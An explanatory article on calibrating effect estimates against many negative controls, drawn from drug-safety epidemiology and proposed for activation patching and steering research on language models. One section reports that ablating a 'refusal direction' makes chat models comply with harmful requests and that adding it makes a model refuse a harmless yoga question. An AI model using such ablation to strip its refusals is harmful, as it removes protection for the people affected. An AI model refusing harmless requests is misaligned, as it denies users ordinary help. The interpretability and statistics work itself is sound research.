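# Calibrating activation patching and steering results against many negative controls

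## What are negative controls, activation patching and steering?

A negative control is a test case that researchers analyze exactly like the case they care about, even though they believe the effect under study is absent from it. If an effect still appears, something other than the supposed cause produced it. Activation patching and steering change the internal state of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, while it runs. AI safety researchers use them to support claims such as "this direction inside the model controls whether it refuses harmful requests". Such claims rest on measured effects, whose size means little without a comparison. Researchers who study drug side effects have an established method for making this comparison with dozens of negative controls, which may or may not carry over to language models.

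### Drug studies and their errors

An observational drug study uses the records of ordinary medical care. Nobody assigns the drug at random; researchers look up who took it and who fell ill. In a case–control design they start from the illness. They collect patients who had the outcome, match them with patients who did not, and compare how many in each group had taken the drug. (The matched patients also go by the name of "controls", which has nothing to do with negative controls.)

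The hospital study *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Gastrointestinal Bleeding* compared the use of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, among patients with and without upper-gut bleeding in Spain and Italy. Of 581 patients with bleeding, 4.0% had used an SSRI in the week before, compared with 3.3% of 1,358 matched patients. The odds of SSRI use were therefore 0.040/0.960 among patients with bleeding and 0.033/0.967 among the matched patients, giving an odds ratio of about 1.2. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.06, where 1 means no association.

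Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the ratio. On this scale, 0 means no association, and a doubling and a halving of the odds are equally far from 0, at 0.69 and −0.69. Each estimate has a standard error, which is roughly how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the study on new patients. The hospital study's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 1.96, which gives a log estimate of 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.32. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from 0 if the drug had no effect. Here it is about 0.85, so the study gives no reason to think that SSRIs cause bleeding.

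A bigger study can look very different. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, ran a case–control analysis of one SSRI, sertraline, on American general-practice records covering 11.2 million people. They found an odds ratio of 2.2, with an interval from 1.9 to 2.5. That is a log estimate of 0.79 with a standard error of 0.07, more than eleven standard errors from zero. By the usual convention, which counts any p-value below 0.05 as significant, the case looks closed. It isn't, because the p-value leaves out one of two kinds of error:

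estimate = true effect + systematic error + random error

Random error comes from having finite data and shrinks as the sample grows. With four times the patients, the standard error roughly halves. Systematic error remains however large the sample is. For example, people who take a drug differ from people who don't, in age or in other illnesses, and if such a difference also affects the outcome, it biases the estimate. Epidemiologists call this confounding. Schuemie points out in *Method Validity* that the ordinary p-value reflects only random error. A huge database can therefore produce a narrow interval around a wrong estimate, and a tiny p-value for a drug that has no effect.

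### Exposure controls and outcome controls

Researchers can't determine the systematic error for sertraline from the data because they don't know its true effect. But when they are confident that a true effect is zero, any estimated effect beyond random error must be systematic error.

Researchers can make a negative control by keeping the outcome and changing the drug to one not known to cause it, which is called an exposure control. Schuemie and colleagues kept gut bleeding as the outcome and replaced sertraline with other drugs, including ferrous gluconate, an iron supplement. They accepted a drug only if neither its label nor a reference book on drug-induced disease listed the bleeding, and if a manual literature search found no study showing that the drug caused it. Doctors prescribe iron for anemia, which bleeding can cause, so an analysis may well find that people who bleed take more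 iron even though the iron did no harm.

Researchers can also make an outcome control by keeping the drug and changing the outcome. In *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) compared treatments for depression. They used ingrown nails as one of their outcome controls because they firmly believed that no depression treatment causes them. An antidepressant that doctors give mostly to the elderly could still be associated with ingrown nails, which are more common in old age. Researchers can use the control to check whether their analysis removes that association, as a good analysis should.

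Even a few negative controls can be informative. Schuemie describes a study of childhood diseases and later multiple sclerosis in which the researchers included three exposures they did not believe could cause multiple sclerosis: a broken arm, a concussion and a tonsillectomy. Two of the three showed a statistically significant association with it.

Absence of a causal effect is not quite enough to make a good negative control. Schuemie and colleagues note that in a study of diet, other foods would probably make good negative controls but the last digit of a person's zip code would not. The digit is random, so its bias is zero, which can't be assumed of any real food. Epidemiologists differ on how closely a control must resemble the case of interest. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two frameworks. One, which goes back to Marc Lipsitch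 and colleagues, requires every control to share its sources of bias with the variable it replaces. The other, used by Schuemie's group, requires only that there be no causal effect, and relies on a large enough set of controls to cover the biases that matter.

### The residual stream and directions in it

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer makes two additions to the vector. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this, in slightly simplified form, as

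x̃ = x + Attention(x), and then x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream because layers add to it rather than replace it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel in which later components can use what earlier ones add. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The numbers inside the model during a particular run are its activations.

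A direction is simply a vector in the same space. The most common recipe for finding one is the difference in means. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, ran the model on all of them, recorded the residual stream at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

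Features the two sets share, such as being instructions in English, largely cancel. The remaining vector reflects whatever distinguishes the sets, which may not be refusal alone. The authors acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent harm or danger, or no easily named concept. They also chose it from many candidates, one for each combination of layer and token position after the instruction. They tested every candidate on validation prompts and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it changed little on harmless prompts.

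### Steering

To steer a model is to add a chosen vector to its activations, or to remove one, in order to change its behavior. Addition is as simple as it sounds:

x′ = x + c·v

where v is the direction and c sets the strength. Removal, or directional ablation, takes away the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With r̂ for the vector r scaled to length 1, this is

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

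The dot product r̂·x measures how much of the direction the activation contains, and after the subtraction it contains none.

Arditi and colleagues removed and added the refusal direction in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they removed it at every layer and token position, the models complied with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

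A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), derives a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions are geometrically distinct, but steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing requests it should answer. A large effect from one direction therefore does not by itself show that only that direction can produce it.

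### Activation patching

In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activation at one site, such as the output of one layer's MLP, with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that site carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this at every layer shows which layers carry that information.

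The clean prompt produces the behavior, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version that doesn't. For a claim about refusal, the clean prompt could be a harmful request, and the corrupted prompt could be the same request with a word or two changed to make it harmless.

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that site is sufficient to restore the behavior, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the site is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a behavior needs two components, A and B, to work together. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone in the clean run destroys the behavior. If either component is enough without the other, restoring A alone restores the behavior and corrupting A alone does nothing. Because the same component can have a large effect in one direction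 and none in the other, any control intervention has to copy in the same direction as the intervention it checks.

### How large is an effect?

The simplest scale is the refusal rate, which is the share of prompts that the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and the effect is the change in this rate. The measure is easy to understand, but it requires a full answer to every prompt and misses any change too small to affect whether the model refuses.

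Their cheaper measure looks only at the first token of the answer. They add up the probabilities of the tokens with which a given model typically begins a refusal, call the sum P, and take the log-odds:

refusal metric = log( P / (1 − P) )

If steering lowers P from 0.90 to 0.20, the metric falls from 2.20 to −1.39, a change of −3.6. This change in log-odds is the logarithm of an odds ratio, like the 0.79 for sertraline.

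Patching experiments more often use the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, "Rome" minus "Paris" in the example above. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when measures disagree. Components add to the residual stream, and their contributions to the logit difference roughly add up too. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model can shrink its preference for the wrong answer, which looks like a partial recovery of the right one.

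Zhao defines the effect of patching from the clean run into the corrupted run as the metric in the patched run minus the metric in the corrupted run. Dividing the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted metrics normalizes it. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch, the effect is 4.5 out of a gap of 6, so the patch recovered 75% of the behavior.

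On any of these scales, the researcher repeats the measurement over many prompts and reports the mean, with a standard error that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Suppose steering changes the refusal metric by −3.6 on average over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 between prompts. The standard error is 0.2, so the effect is 18 standard errors from zero and the p-value is extremely small. The researcher can therefore reject the hypothesis that steering had no effect on refusal, but few people would have expected adding a large vector to a model's activations to have no effect.

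### The usual comparison

A common baseline is the same model with no intervention, which Arditi and colleagues use for their main steering results. This comparison shows that the behavior changed, but not why. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) list some possible causes: the intended concept, a broadly disruptive direction, an artifact of how the researchers built the vector, or a general tendency to oppose the user.

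Luo and colleagues describe the standard control as steering with a random direction of the same length and checking that it has a smaller effect. Studies often use very few random directions. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model toward stories with more changes in the relations between characters. They generated 100 stories per condition at each steering strength and compared their direction with no steering and with one fixed random vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors. Luo and colleagues tested 320 directions generated by each of three methods.

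Testing one random direction doesn't show how much the effects of random directions vary. If the target direction moves the refusal metric by 3.6 and a random one moves it by 0.5, the difference looks impressive, but another random direction might have moved it by 0.1 or by 3. A random vector may also be too unlike a vector built from real prompts to share its biases. In drug safety, researchers would fit a distribution to the estimates from dozens of negative controls and judge the new result against it. Doing the same for a direction inside a language model would require estimating how large an effect irrelevant interventions produce.

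## How does drug-safety research turn negative controls into calibrated p-values?

Schuemie and colleagues introduced the method in 2014. They repeated three published analyses on other databases, then ran the same analyses on negative controls. The first analysis was the case–control study of sertraline and gut bleeding. The second examined the same drug and outcome with a self-controlled case series, which includes only people who had the outcome. It compares how often the outcome happened while they were taking the drug with how often it happened while they weren't. Lasting differences between people, such as sex, can't bias this comparison, but anything that changes during a person's life can. The third was a cohort study, which starts from the treatment instead of the illness. It compared liver injury in tuberculosis patients taking the drug isoniazid with liver injury in other tuberculosis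 patients.

All three gave clear results by the usual standard, with every p-value below 0.001. The odds ratio for isoniazid was 4.0. For sertraline, the case–control study gave an odds ratio of 2.2 and the self-controlled series gave a rate ratio of 2.1. The original studies had found similar results.

If these p-values were valid, about 5% of the negative controls would also come out as significant. Instead, 17 of 34 did in the cohort study, 33 of 46 in the case–control study, and 33 of 46 in the self-controlled series, though not the same 33. All the significant controls in the two bleeding analyses appeared to cause harm, and many of these presumably harmless drugs had odds ratios at least as high as sertraline's.

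### Fitting a distribution to the bias

For each negative control i, the analysis produces a log estimate y_i and a standard error τ_i. Let β_i be the bias, or systematic error: the log estimate that the study would have produced for that control with infinitely many patients. Schuemie and colleagues make two assumptions, in which N(a, b) stands for a normal distribution with mean a and variance b:

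y_i ~ N(β_i, τ_i²)

β_i ~ N(μ, σ²)

The first line describes random error. Ordinary p-values use the same line with β_i set to zero. The second line treats the biases of different controls as draws from a single normal distribution, called the empirical null distribution. Its mean μ is the average bias of the design, and its standard deviation σ measures how much the bias varies from one drug to the next.

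Nobody can observe β_i directly. The likelihood therefore averages over every value it could have, weighting each by its probability:

L(μ, σ) = ∏ ∫ p(y_i | β_i, τ_i) p(β_i | μ, σ) dβ_i

The fitted μ and σ are the values that make this product as large as possible. Because both distributions are normal, the integral has a simple solution, in which the two variances add:

y_i ~ N(μ, σ² + τ_i²)

The plain standard deviation of the control estimates would overstate how much bias varies, because it also includes random error. A plain mean would weight every control equally, even though the amount of random error differs enormously between drugs. In the 2014 data, 67 people had taken the least common control drug and 884,644 the most common. Among the bleeding controls, disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence, had a rate ratio of 5.4, but its standard error was 0.60, so much of the apparent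 bias could be chance. For a given σ, the best estimate of μ is an average in which each control has weight 1/(σ² + τ_i²), so imprecise controls like disulfiram count for less.

The calibrated p-value for a new drug, with estimate y and standard error τ, depends on one more assumption, exchangeability: the new drug's systematic error comes from the same distribution as that of the controls. If the drug has no effect, its estimate should then follow N(μ, σ² + τ²), and the test statistic is

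z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

The two-sided calibrated p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable lies at least |z| from zero. When μ and σ are both zero, it equals the ordinary p-value.

Critics attack the exchangeability assumption. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) themselves call it "a leap of faith", but a smaller one than assuming that a study has no systematic error.

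### Why a larger study doesn't help

In the same paper, Schuemie and colleagues used a simulation to show how the two kinds of error behave. They gave each simulated person a trait Z, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The probability of taking the drug was 0.3 + 0.1Z, and the probability of falling ill was 0.03 + 0.01Z. The drug had no effect, so any lasting association came from confounding by Z.

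These probabilities give an odds ratio of about 1.17 in an infinite sample, even though the true value is 1. With 10,000 people, an estimate of 1.17 would have a 95% interval from about 0.92 to 1.50, which includes the true value. With a million people, the interval would narrow to about 1.14 to 1.20, which excludes it.

In the model, adding patients reduces τ but doesn't change β. It doesn't reduce σ either, because σ describes how bias varies between drugs, and that variation would remain even if every study were infinitely large. Adding negative controls improves the estimate of σ, but only a better design or better data can reduce σ itself.

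This is also why the method works with effect estimates instead of z-scores, which are the estimates divided by their standard errors. Earlier methods fit an empirical null distribution to z-scores, but they were developed for experiments that run thousands of similar tests with about the same sample size. A bias of 0.2 produces a z-score of 1 when the standard error is 0.2, but 10 when it is 0.02. When Schuemie and colleagues tried these methods on drug data, commonly used drugs with ratios barely above 1 were still significant, even in a design with an obvious upward bias, because their large samples produced large z-scores.

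### The sertraline example

Schuemie's group distributes the method as a package for the statistics software R. The package's tutorial, *Empirical calibration of p-values*, uses sertraline and gut bleeding as its example. It comes from Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), a research network that develops tools for studying medical records. The tutorial's numbers come from the self-controlled case series, not from the case–control study with the odds ratio of 2.2. The tutorial describes the source as an insurance claims database, but the package manual, Schuemie and Suchard's *EmpiricalCalibration* (2025), identifies it as the general-practice records used in 2014. The data set has 45 negative controls, one fewer than in the 2014 paper.

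The log rate ratio for sertraline is 0.733, with a standard error of 0.074. The ordinary test divides the first by the second and gets 9.9. The p-value is about 3 × 10⁻²³, which R rounds to zero.

The distribution fitted to the negative controls has a mean of 0.792 and a standard deviation of 0.283. A typical harmless drug in this design therefore appears to more than double the rate of bleeding, since a log ratio of 0.792 is a ratio of 2.2. The calibrated statistic is

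z = (0.733 − 0.792) / √(0.283² + 0.074²) = −0.059 / 0.293 = −0.20

which gives a p-value of 0.84. Sertraline's estimate is slightly lower than that of the average negative control.

With four times as many patients and the same estimate, the ordinary statistic would double to almost 20. The calibrated statistic would change only from −0.20 to −0.21, because σ already accounts for nearly all of its denominator.

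A drug whose rate ratio was estimated as precisely as sertraline's would need a ratio above about 3.9 or below about 1.24 to reach a calibrated p-value below 0.05. In this design, a drug that appears to raise the rate of bleeding by 20% would count as significantly protective, even though its ratio is above 1, because harmless drugs usually appear to raise the rate by much more. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the drug has the same kind of bias as the controls.

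The fitted distribution is itself uncertain. OHDSI gives a 95% credible interval of 0.67 to 0.91 for the mean, and the interval for the standard deviation works out to roughly 0.21 to 0.41. Given this uncertainty, the calibrated p-value for sertraline could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.99. The conclusion is the same across that range, but it could change for a drug whose p-value is close to the significance threshold.

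### Checking the calibration on the controls

If the calibration works, about 5% of negative controls should have a calibrated p-value below 0.05. Testing a control against a distribution fitted partly to that control would make the calibration look better than it is. Schuemie and colleagues therefore used a leave-one-out check. For each control, they fitted μ and σ to all the others and used that fit to compute the control's calibrated p-value.

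| | Isoniazid, cohort | Sertraline, case–control | Sertraline, self-controlled series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls significant before calibration | 17 of 34 | 33 of 46 | 33 of 46 |
| Mean bias μ | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Controls significant after calibration | 2 of 34 | 5 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Calibrated p-value of the drug under study | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

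Five of 46 is 11%, about twice the target. If the controls were independent, a perfectly calibrated test would produce five or more about 8% of the time, so this could easily be chance. The check shows that a single normal distribution describes these controls reasonably well, and more flexible shapes did no better in the paper. It can't test whether sertraline's bias comes from the same distribution, because sertraline's true effect is unknown.

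Isoniazid's result remained statistically significant after calibration, even though the cohort study it came from had the largest σ of the designs. The average bias in that study was close to zero, but the bias varied enough that a harmless drug could easily show an odds ratio anywhere between 0.33 and 2.7. Isoniazid's odds ratio of 4.0 lies outside that range. Its log estimate is 1.39 with a standard error of about 0.20, and accounting for the mean and spread of the bias gives z = 1.44/0.58 = 2.5.

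The authors also checked whether a few badly chosen controls explained the result in the case–control study. Six of the control drugs, including the iron supplement, treat a cause or a consequence of the bleeding. Without those six, the mean bias fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and σ from 0.35 to 0.22. Sertraline's log estimate of 0.79 is still very close to the average expected for a harmless drug.

### How many published findings would survive?

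Schuemie and colleagues then extracted effect estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies published in the medical literature over ten years. Of these estimates, 82% were statistically significant. The researchers had no negative controls for these studies, so they assumed a distribution of bias. When they assumed a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, only 38% of the estimates remained significant. The paper's best-known figure, that at least 54% of findings with p below 0.05 would lose their significance, comes from this drop from 82% to 38%. When they assumed a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only 14% of the estimates remained significant.

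The words "at least" are justified only if the assumed bias is mild. It is milder than in any of the three designs measured, but three designs are a small sample of the literature, and some later studies have had much less bias. The figure is better read as a calculation of how fragile published p-values are than as a measured error rate. A finding that loses its significance may still be true.

The authors expected calibration to prevent false positives while "vastly increasing" the number of real effects that researchers miss. A design with a σ of 0.5 can't reliably detect a true doubling of risk, however many patients it includes.

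### From p-values to confidence intervals

A calibrated p-value only tests whether an effect is zero. Researchers usually want to know how large the effect is too, which requires knowing how the analysis behaves when the true effect isn't zero. For example, an analysis that is accurate for harmless drugs might underestimate large effects. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to confidence intervals by adding positive controls, which are cases with a known nonzero effect.

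Good positive controls are hard to find in medicine because few drug effects are well established for any given question, and their exact size is rarely known. Doctors also change their behavior once they know a drug is harmful, for example by monitoring patients more closely, which can hide the effect in the records. Schuemie and colleagues therefore made their own positive controls.

One of their examples compares dabigatran and warfarin, two drugs that prevent blood clots. Ingrown nails again serve as an outcome control, with a true ratio of 1. If n patients developed one while taking dabigatran, adding n simulated cases to that group doubles the risk and raises the true ratio to 2. The researchers added simulated cases for each negative control with enough data, aiming for true ratios of 1.5, 2 and 4.

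The researchers fitted a model that predicts each outcome from the patients' records, and assigned the simulated cases according to the predicted risk. Assigning them at random would have made the new cases free of confounding, and the analysis would have looked better than it is. For ingrown nails, the strongest predictors included an earlier fungal nail infection and being female. An analysis that did not adjust for confounding then estimated ratios of 0.89, 1.33, 1.75 and 3.30, where the true values were 1, 1.5, 2 and 4.

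With controls at several true effects, the researchers can fit a systematic-error model, which describes how the bias changes with the true log effect θ:

y ~ N(a + bθ, σ(θ)² + τ²)

An unbiased analysis has a = 0 and b = 1, while a b below 1 means that the analysis pulls estimates toward zero. (The formula printed in the 2018 paper adds an extra θ to the mean, which would make b = 0 the unbiased value, but the paper's results and the software use b = 1.) The spread can also change with θ. The 2018 paper models the logarithm of σ(θ) as a linear function of θ. Schuemie later used a variance that is linear in the absolute size of θ, and the current software makes the standard deviation linear by default. The slope of the spread was close to zero in three of the paper's four analyses, so the choice of model for the spread would have made little difference to them.

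The calibrated 95% interval contains every true effect θ that would make the observed estimate unsurprising. Its limits are the two solutions of

(a + bθ − y) / √(σ(θ)² + τ²) = ±1.96

Schuemie and Suchard (2023), in *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, apply this to the unadjusted comparison of dabigatran and warfarin. The estimated ratio for gut bleeding was 0.70, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.80, so dabigatran seemed clearly safer. The fitted model had a = −0.067, b = 0.933 and a σ of about 0.19. Solving a + bθ = y gives

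θ = (−0.358 + 0.067) / 0.933 = −0.312

or a ratio of 0.73. The point estimate has barely changed, but the calibrated interval runs from 0.48 to 1.11. The data are now compatible with dabigatran halving the risk and with no difference at all.

### Do the calibrated intervals contain the truth?

A 95% interval should include the true value 95% of the time. Schuemie and colleagues tested this in four analyses, two of dabigatran and two of SSRIs. Before calibration, the share of intervals that included the true value ranged from 6% to 88%, depending on the analysis and the size of the true effect. After calibration it ranged from 91% to 100%.

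They confirmed this with another leave-one-out check, this time leaving out each negative control together with the positive controls they had made from it. These controls all share the same real patients and much the same bias, so leaving out only one would have kept information about its bias in the data used for calibration.

The two dabigatran analyses also show how much σ depends on the design. The unadjusted analysis had a σ of about 0.19 when the true effect was zero. The other matched patients who had a similar estimated probability of receiving either drug, and its σ was about 0.05. The matching may not explain the whole difference, because the analyses used different databases and somewhat different patients. Calibration hardly changed the interval in the second analysis, but the controls were still needed to show that the bias was so small.

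The good coverage at nonzero effects is weaker evidence than it appears, because the simulated cases are based only on recorded characteristics. Confounding by unrecorded factors is present in the original cases but missing from the simulated ones, so the positive controls may understate the true bias. Bots and colleagues point out that the procedure also assumes the simulated outcomes have the same measurement error as the real ones. The check can't detect a flaw in how the synthetic cases are generated, because it compares them only with others generated the same way.

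Researchers who have no positive controls can still calibrate an interval if they assume that the bias is the same for every true effect size. The software does this by fixing b at 1 and keeping σ constant. Schuemie and Suchard warn that if the analysis pulls large effects toward zero, the intervals will include the truth less often than they should.

Calibration can be tested without synthetic cases by checking whether estimates from different databases agree. Schuemie reports that in a study of depression treatments, 58% of the estimates were reasonably consistent across databases before calibration and 83% were afterward. This is encouraging, but some of the improvement is automatic because calibration widens the intervals, which makes estimates more likely to count as consistent.

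### Measuring how bad a design is

The mean bias alone is a poor summary of a design. In the isoniazid study it was close to zero, yet individual drugs could be far off in either direction. The expected absolute systematic error, or EASE, combines μ and σ in a single number by averaging the size of the bias without regard to its sign:

EASE = ∫ |β| p(β | μ, σ) dβ

When μ is zero, EASE is about 0.8σ. When μ is large compared with σ, it is close to |μ|.

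Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective study validity diagnostics*, propose using EASE to decide whether a study is fit to interpret, with a threshold of 0.25. If the bias is centered on zero, an EASE of 0.25 means that a true ratio of 1 will appear as a value between 0.54 and 1.85 in 95% of cases. They argue that researchers should compute EASE before they look at the result they care about, and that if it is above the threshold, they should redesign the study or leave the result unseen.

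All three analyses from 2014 fail this standard. Their fitted distributions imply an EASE of about 0.43 for the isoniazid study, 0.90 for the case–control study and 0.79 for the self-controlled series. The same research group would now try to replace the design that produced isoniazid's calibrated p-value of 0.01. Calibration can adjust a p-value for the systematic error of a bad design, but it can't recover the information that a better design would have provided.

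Conover and colleagues tested the idea on 11,716 analyses of negative controls in comparisons of blood-pressure drugs. These had an EASE of 0.38, and 15.2% of the 95% intervals excluded the true value. They then kept only the 1,633 analyses that passed five diagnostics. For these, EASE fell to zero and 3.9% of the intervals excluded the true value.

Most of the improvement came from one diagnostic, which requires that at least half of the patients could realistically have received either drug. That diagnostic alone lowered EASE to 0.02, while filtering by the EASE threshold alone lowered it only from 0.38 to 0.35. For the threshold filter, Conover and colleagues calculated EASE from a smaller, more carefully selected set of negative controls than the one they used to judge the outcome. A low EASE in the smaller set was therefore a weak guide to the bias in the larger one. Some controls in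 the larger set may also have had real effects, because the team chose them by looser criteria.

### A study of stress and skin disease

Researchers outside Schuemie's group now use the method too. Curman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, compared 399,615 American patients with a recorded diagnosis of stress to the same number of matched patients without one. Of the eight skin diseases they examined, only hidradenitis suppurativa, which causes painful lumps under the skin, showed an increase in risk. Its hazard ratio, which compares how quickly new cases appear in the two groups, was 1.20 (interval 1.13 to 1.27, p < 0.0001).

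The team originally planned two negative control outcomes, appendix removal and age-related hearing loss, and neither was significantly associated with stress. After peer review they added 20 more, including ingrown nails, plantar warts and tennis elbow. At the strict threshold of 0.00625, which the team used because it was testing eight diseases, ten of the 22 were significant before calibration and none were afterward.

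The fitted distribution was narrow and centered on a hazard ratio of 1.02, with 95% of harmless associations expected between 0.88 and 1.18. Its EASE was 0.062, far below the proposed limit of 0.25, yet nearly half of the controls had been significant. With so many patients, the random error was tiny, and even a 6% bias was enough to produce a small p-value. A design can therefore pass the EASE threshold and still need calibration if the effects under study are small.

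For hidradenitis, calibration lowered the hazard ratio from 1.20 to 1.17 and widened the interval to 1.00–1.37. The p-value rose to 0.049, well above the threshold of 0.00625, and Curman and colleagues concluded that they couldn't separate the association from the remaining systematic error. The associations remained for two positive controls, depression and burns, which have established links to stress. The hazard ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.32 for depression and from 1.56 to 1.53 for burns, and both intervals stayed well above 1.

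A distribution fitted to 22 controls will rarely leave any of them as outliers, so the fall from ten to none is weak evidence on its own. The positive controls survived, which is more informative because it shows that the procedure doesn't erase every finding. One weakness is that the team selected 20 of the 22 controls after seeing the hidradenitis result. The calibrated interval begins at 1.00, so a somewhat different selection could have moved its lower limit above or below that value.

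## Does the calibration hold when the controls are biased differently from the drug under study?

The calibrated p-value of 0.84 for sertraline relies on the biases of 45 other drugs, because nobody can measure sertraline's own. This is valid only if sertraline is exchangeable with those drugs, meaning that shuffling the labels on all 46 biases would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. In practice, the researcher must have no reason to expect sertraline's bias to be larger, smaller or more variable than that of a randomly chosen control. The calibration also makes the separate assumption that the biases are normally distributed.

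Exchangeability doesn't require the biases to be equal, or even to have the same causes. *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2016), a reply to critics, gives the example of confounding by indication, where the condition that leads a doctor to prescribe a drug also affects the outcome. A researcher who suspects this problem in the target doesn't need controls that all have it too. Schuemie says his group relies on many varied controls instead of closely matched ones because the true confounding structure is "unknowable", and even if it were known, a control with exactly that structure and no causal effect probably wouldn't exist.

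### What happens if the assumption is false?

Suppose a drug has no effect but a fixed bias b, and the study is so large that random error is negligible. The calibrated statistic is then (b − μ)/σ, so the drug will always come out as significant if b is more than 1.96σ from the controls' mean bias μ, and never if it is closer. The error rate for any single drug in such a study is therefore either 0 or 100%. The 5% error rate is an average over many drugs whose biases follow the fitted distribution.

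With less data, the false positive rate changes more gradually as the spread of the controls' biases (σ) grows. Suppose the controls have a mean bias of 0.4 on the log scale (a ratio of about 1.5), and the target has no bias, no effect and a standard error of 0.1. The ordinary p-value correctly gives 5% false positives. If σ is 0.1, calibration raises the rate to 89%, and all of the false positives make the drug look protective. If σ is 0.3, the rate is only 1.4%. The same mismatch can therefore make the test far too lenient or too strict, depending on how much the controls' biases differ from each other.

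The strict case also makes real harm harder to detect. With a σ of 0.3, an estimate would need to exceed a ratio of about 2.8 to count as evidence of harm. The estimate for a drug that truly doubled the risk would almost never be that high, although the ordinary test would detect the harm practically every time.

### The critique and the reply

In *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) used simulated and real data to show that calibration produced fewer false positives than intended under mild violations of its assumptions and more under extreme ones. Calibration also substantially increased type II errors (real effects that the test misses). They pointed out that nobody knows how badly real studies violate the assumptions and called routine use of the method "premature".

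Their "medium" simulation gave the controls a mean odds ratio of 3 while the targets had little bias. It was meant to represent a newly approved drug with older drugs as its exposure controls. In the years after approval, doctors change whom they prescribe a drug to, how often they use it off-label and which alternatives they consider. The new drug's bias could therefore differ from that of every older drug in the panel.

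Schuemie and colleagues replied that the controls' bias in this simulation was unrealistically large and uniform. A sensible researcher who saw odds ratios of 3 for one harmless drug after another would distrust the design and might drop it. To show that real bias is less uniform, they presented a panel from a comparison of two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac. Its outcome controls included ingrown nails, hay fever and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Without adjustment for confounding, the estimates were too high on average, because doctors tend to give celecoxib to frailer patients, but some individual estimates were too low.

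In that unadjusted analysis, no ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could reach calibrated significance, however many patients the study included. Those limits imply a mean bias of about 0.12 and a σ of about 0.32. An unbiased target would lie well inside this distribution, so calibration would be conservative. The leave-one-out check also worked well, even though the controls had little in common medically.

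The authors accepted that calibration costs power but blamed the design. When they matched patients on their estimated probability of receiving each drug, most of the bias disappeared, and calibrated and ordinary p-values nearly agreed. A researcher who is mainly worried about missing a real harm should, in their view, keep the calibrated p-value and use a more lenient threshold than 0.05. The extra false positives would then at least be a known quantity. (They are known only if exchangeability holds.)

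Leave-one-out tests whether the controls are exchangeable with each other. The reply also concedes that there is "no evidence" that this exchangeability extends to pairs outside the panel, but argues that the target's bias probably falls within the controls' range because that range is so wide.

### Does a realistic panel protect against a mismatch?

The claim that a mean odds ratio of 3 is unrealistic is weaker than it looks. In the 2014 case–control study by Schuemie's group, the negative controls had a mean bias of 0.90, which is an odds ratio of about 2.5. They were also far from uniform, with a σ of 0.35. Now suppose a new drug with no effect happened to have no bias in that design, and the researchers measured it as precisely as sertraline. Its estimate would be around 0, and the calibrated statistic would be

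z = (0 − 0.90) / √(0.35² + 0.07²) = −2.5

for a p-value of 0.01. Calibration would typically declare a harmless and useless drug significantly protective. The self-controlled series, with a mean of 0.79 and a σ of 0.28, gives z = −2.7. So a varied panel isn't enough. Its spread has to be large relative to the distance between its mean and the target's bias.

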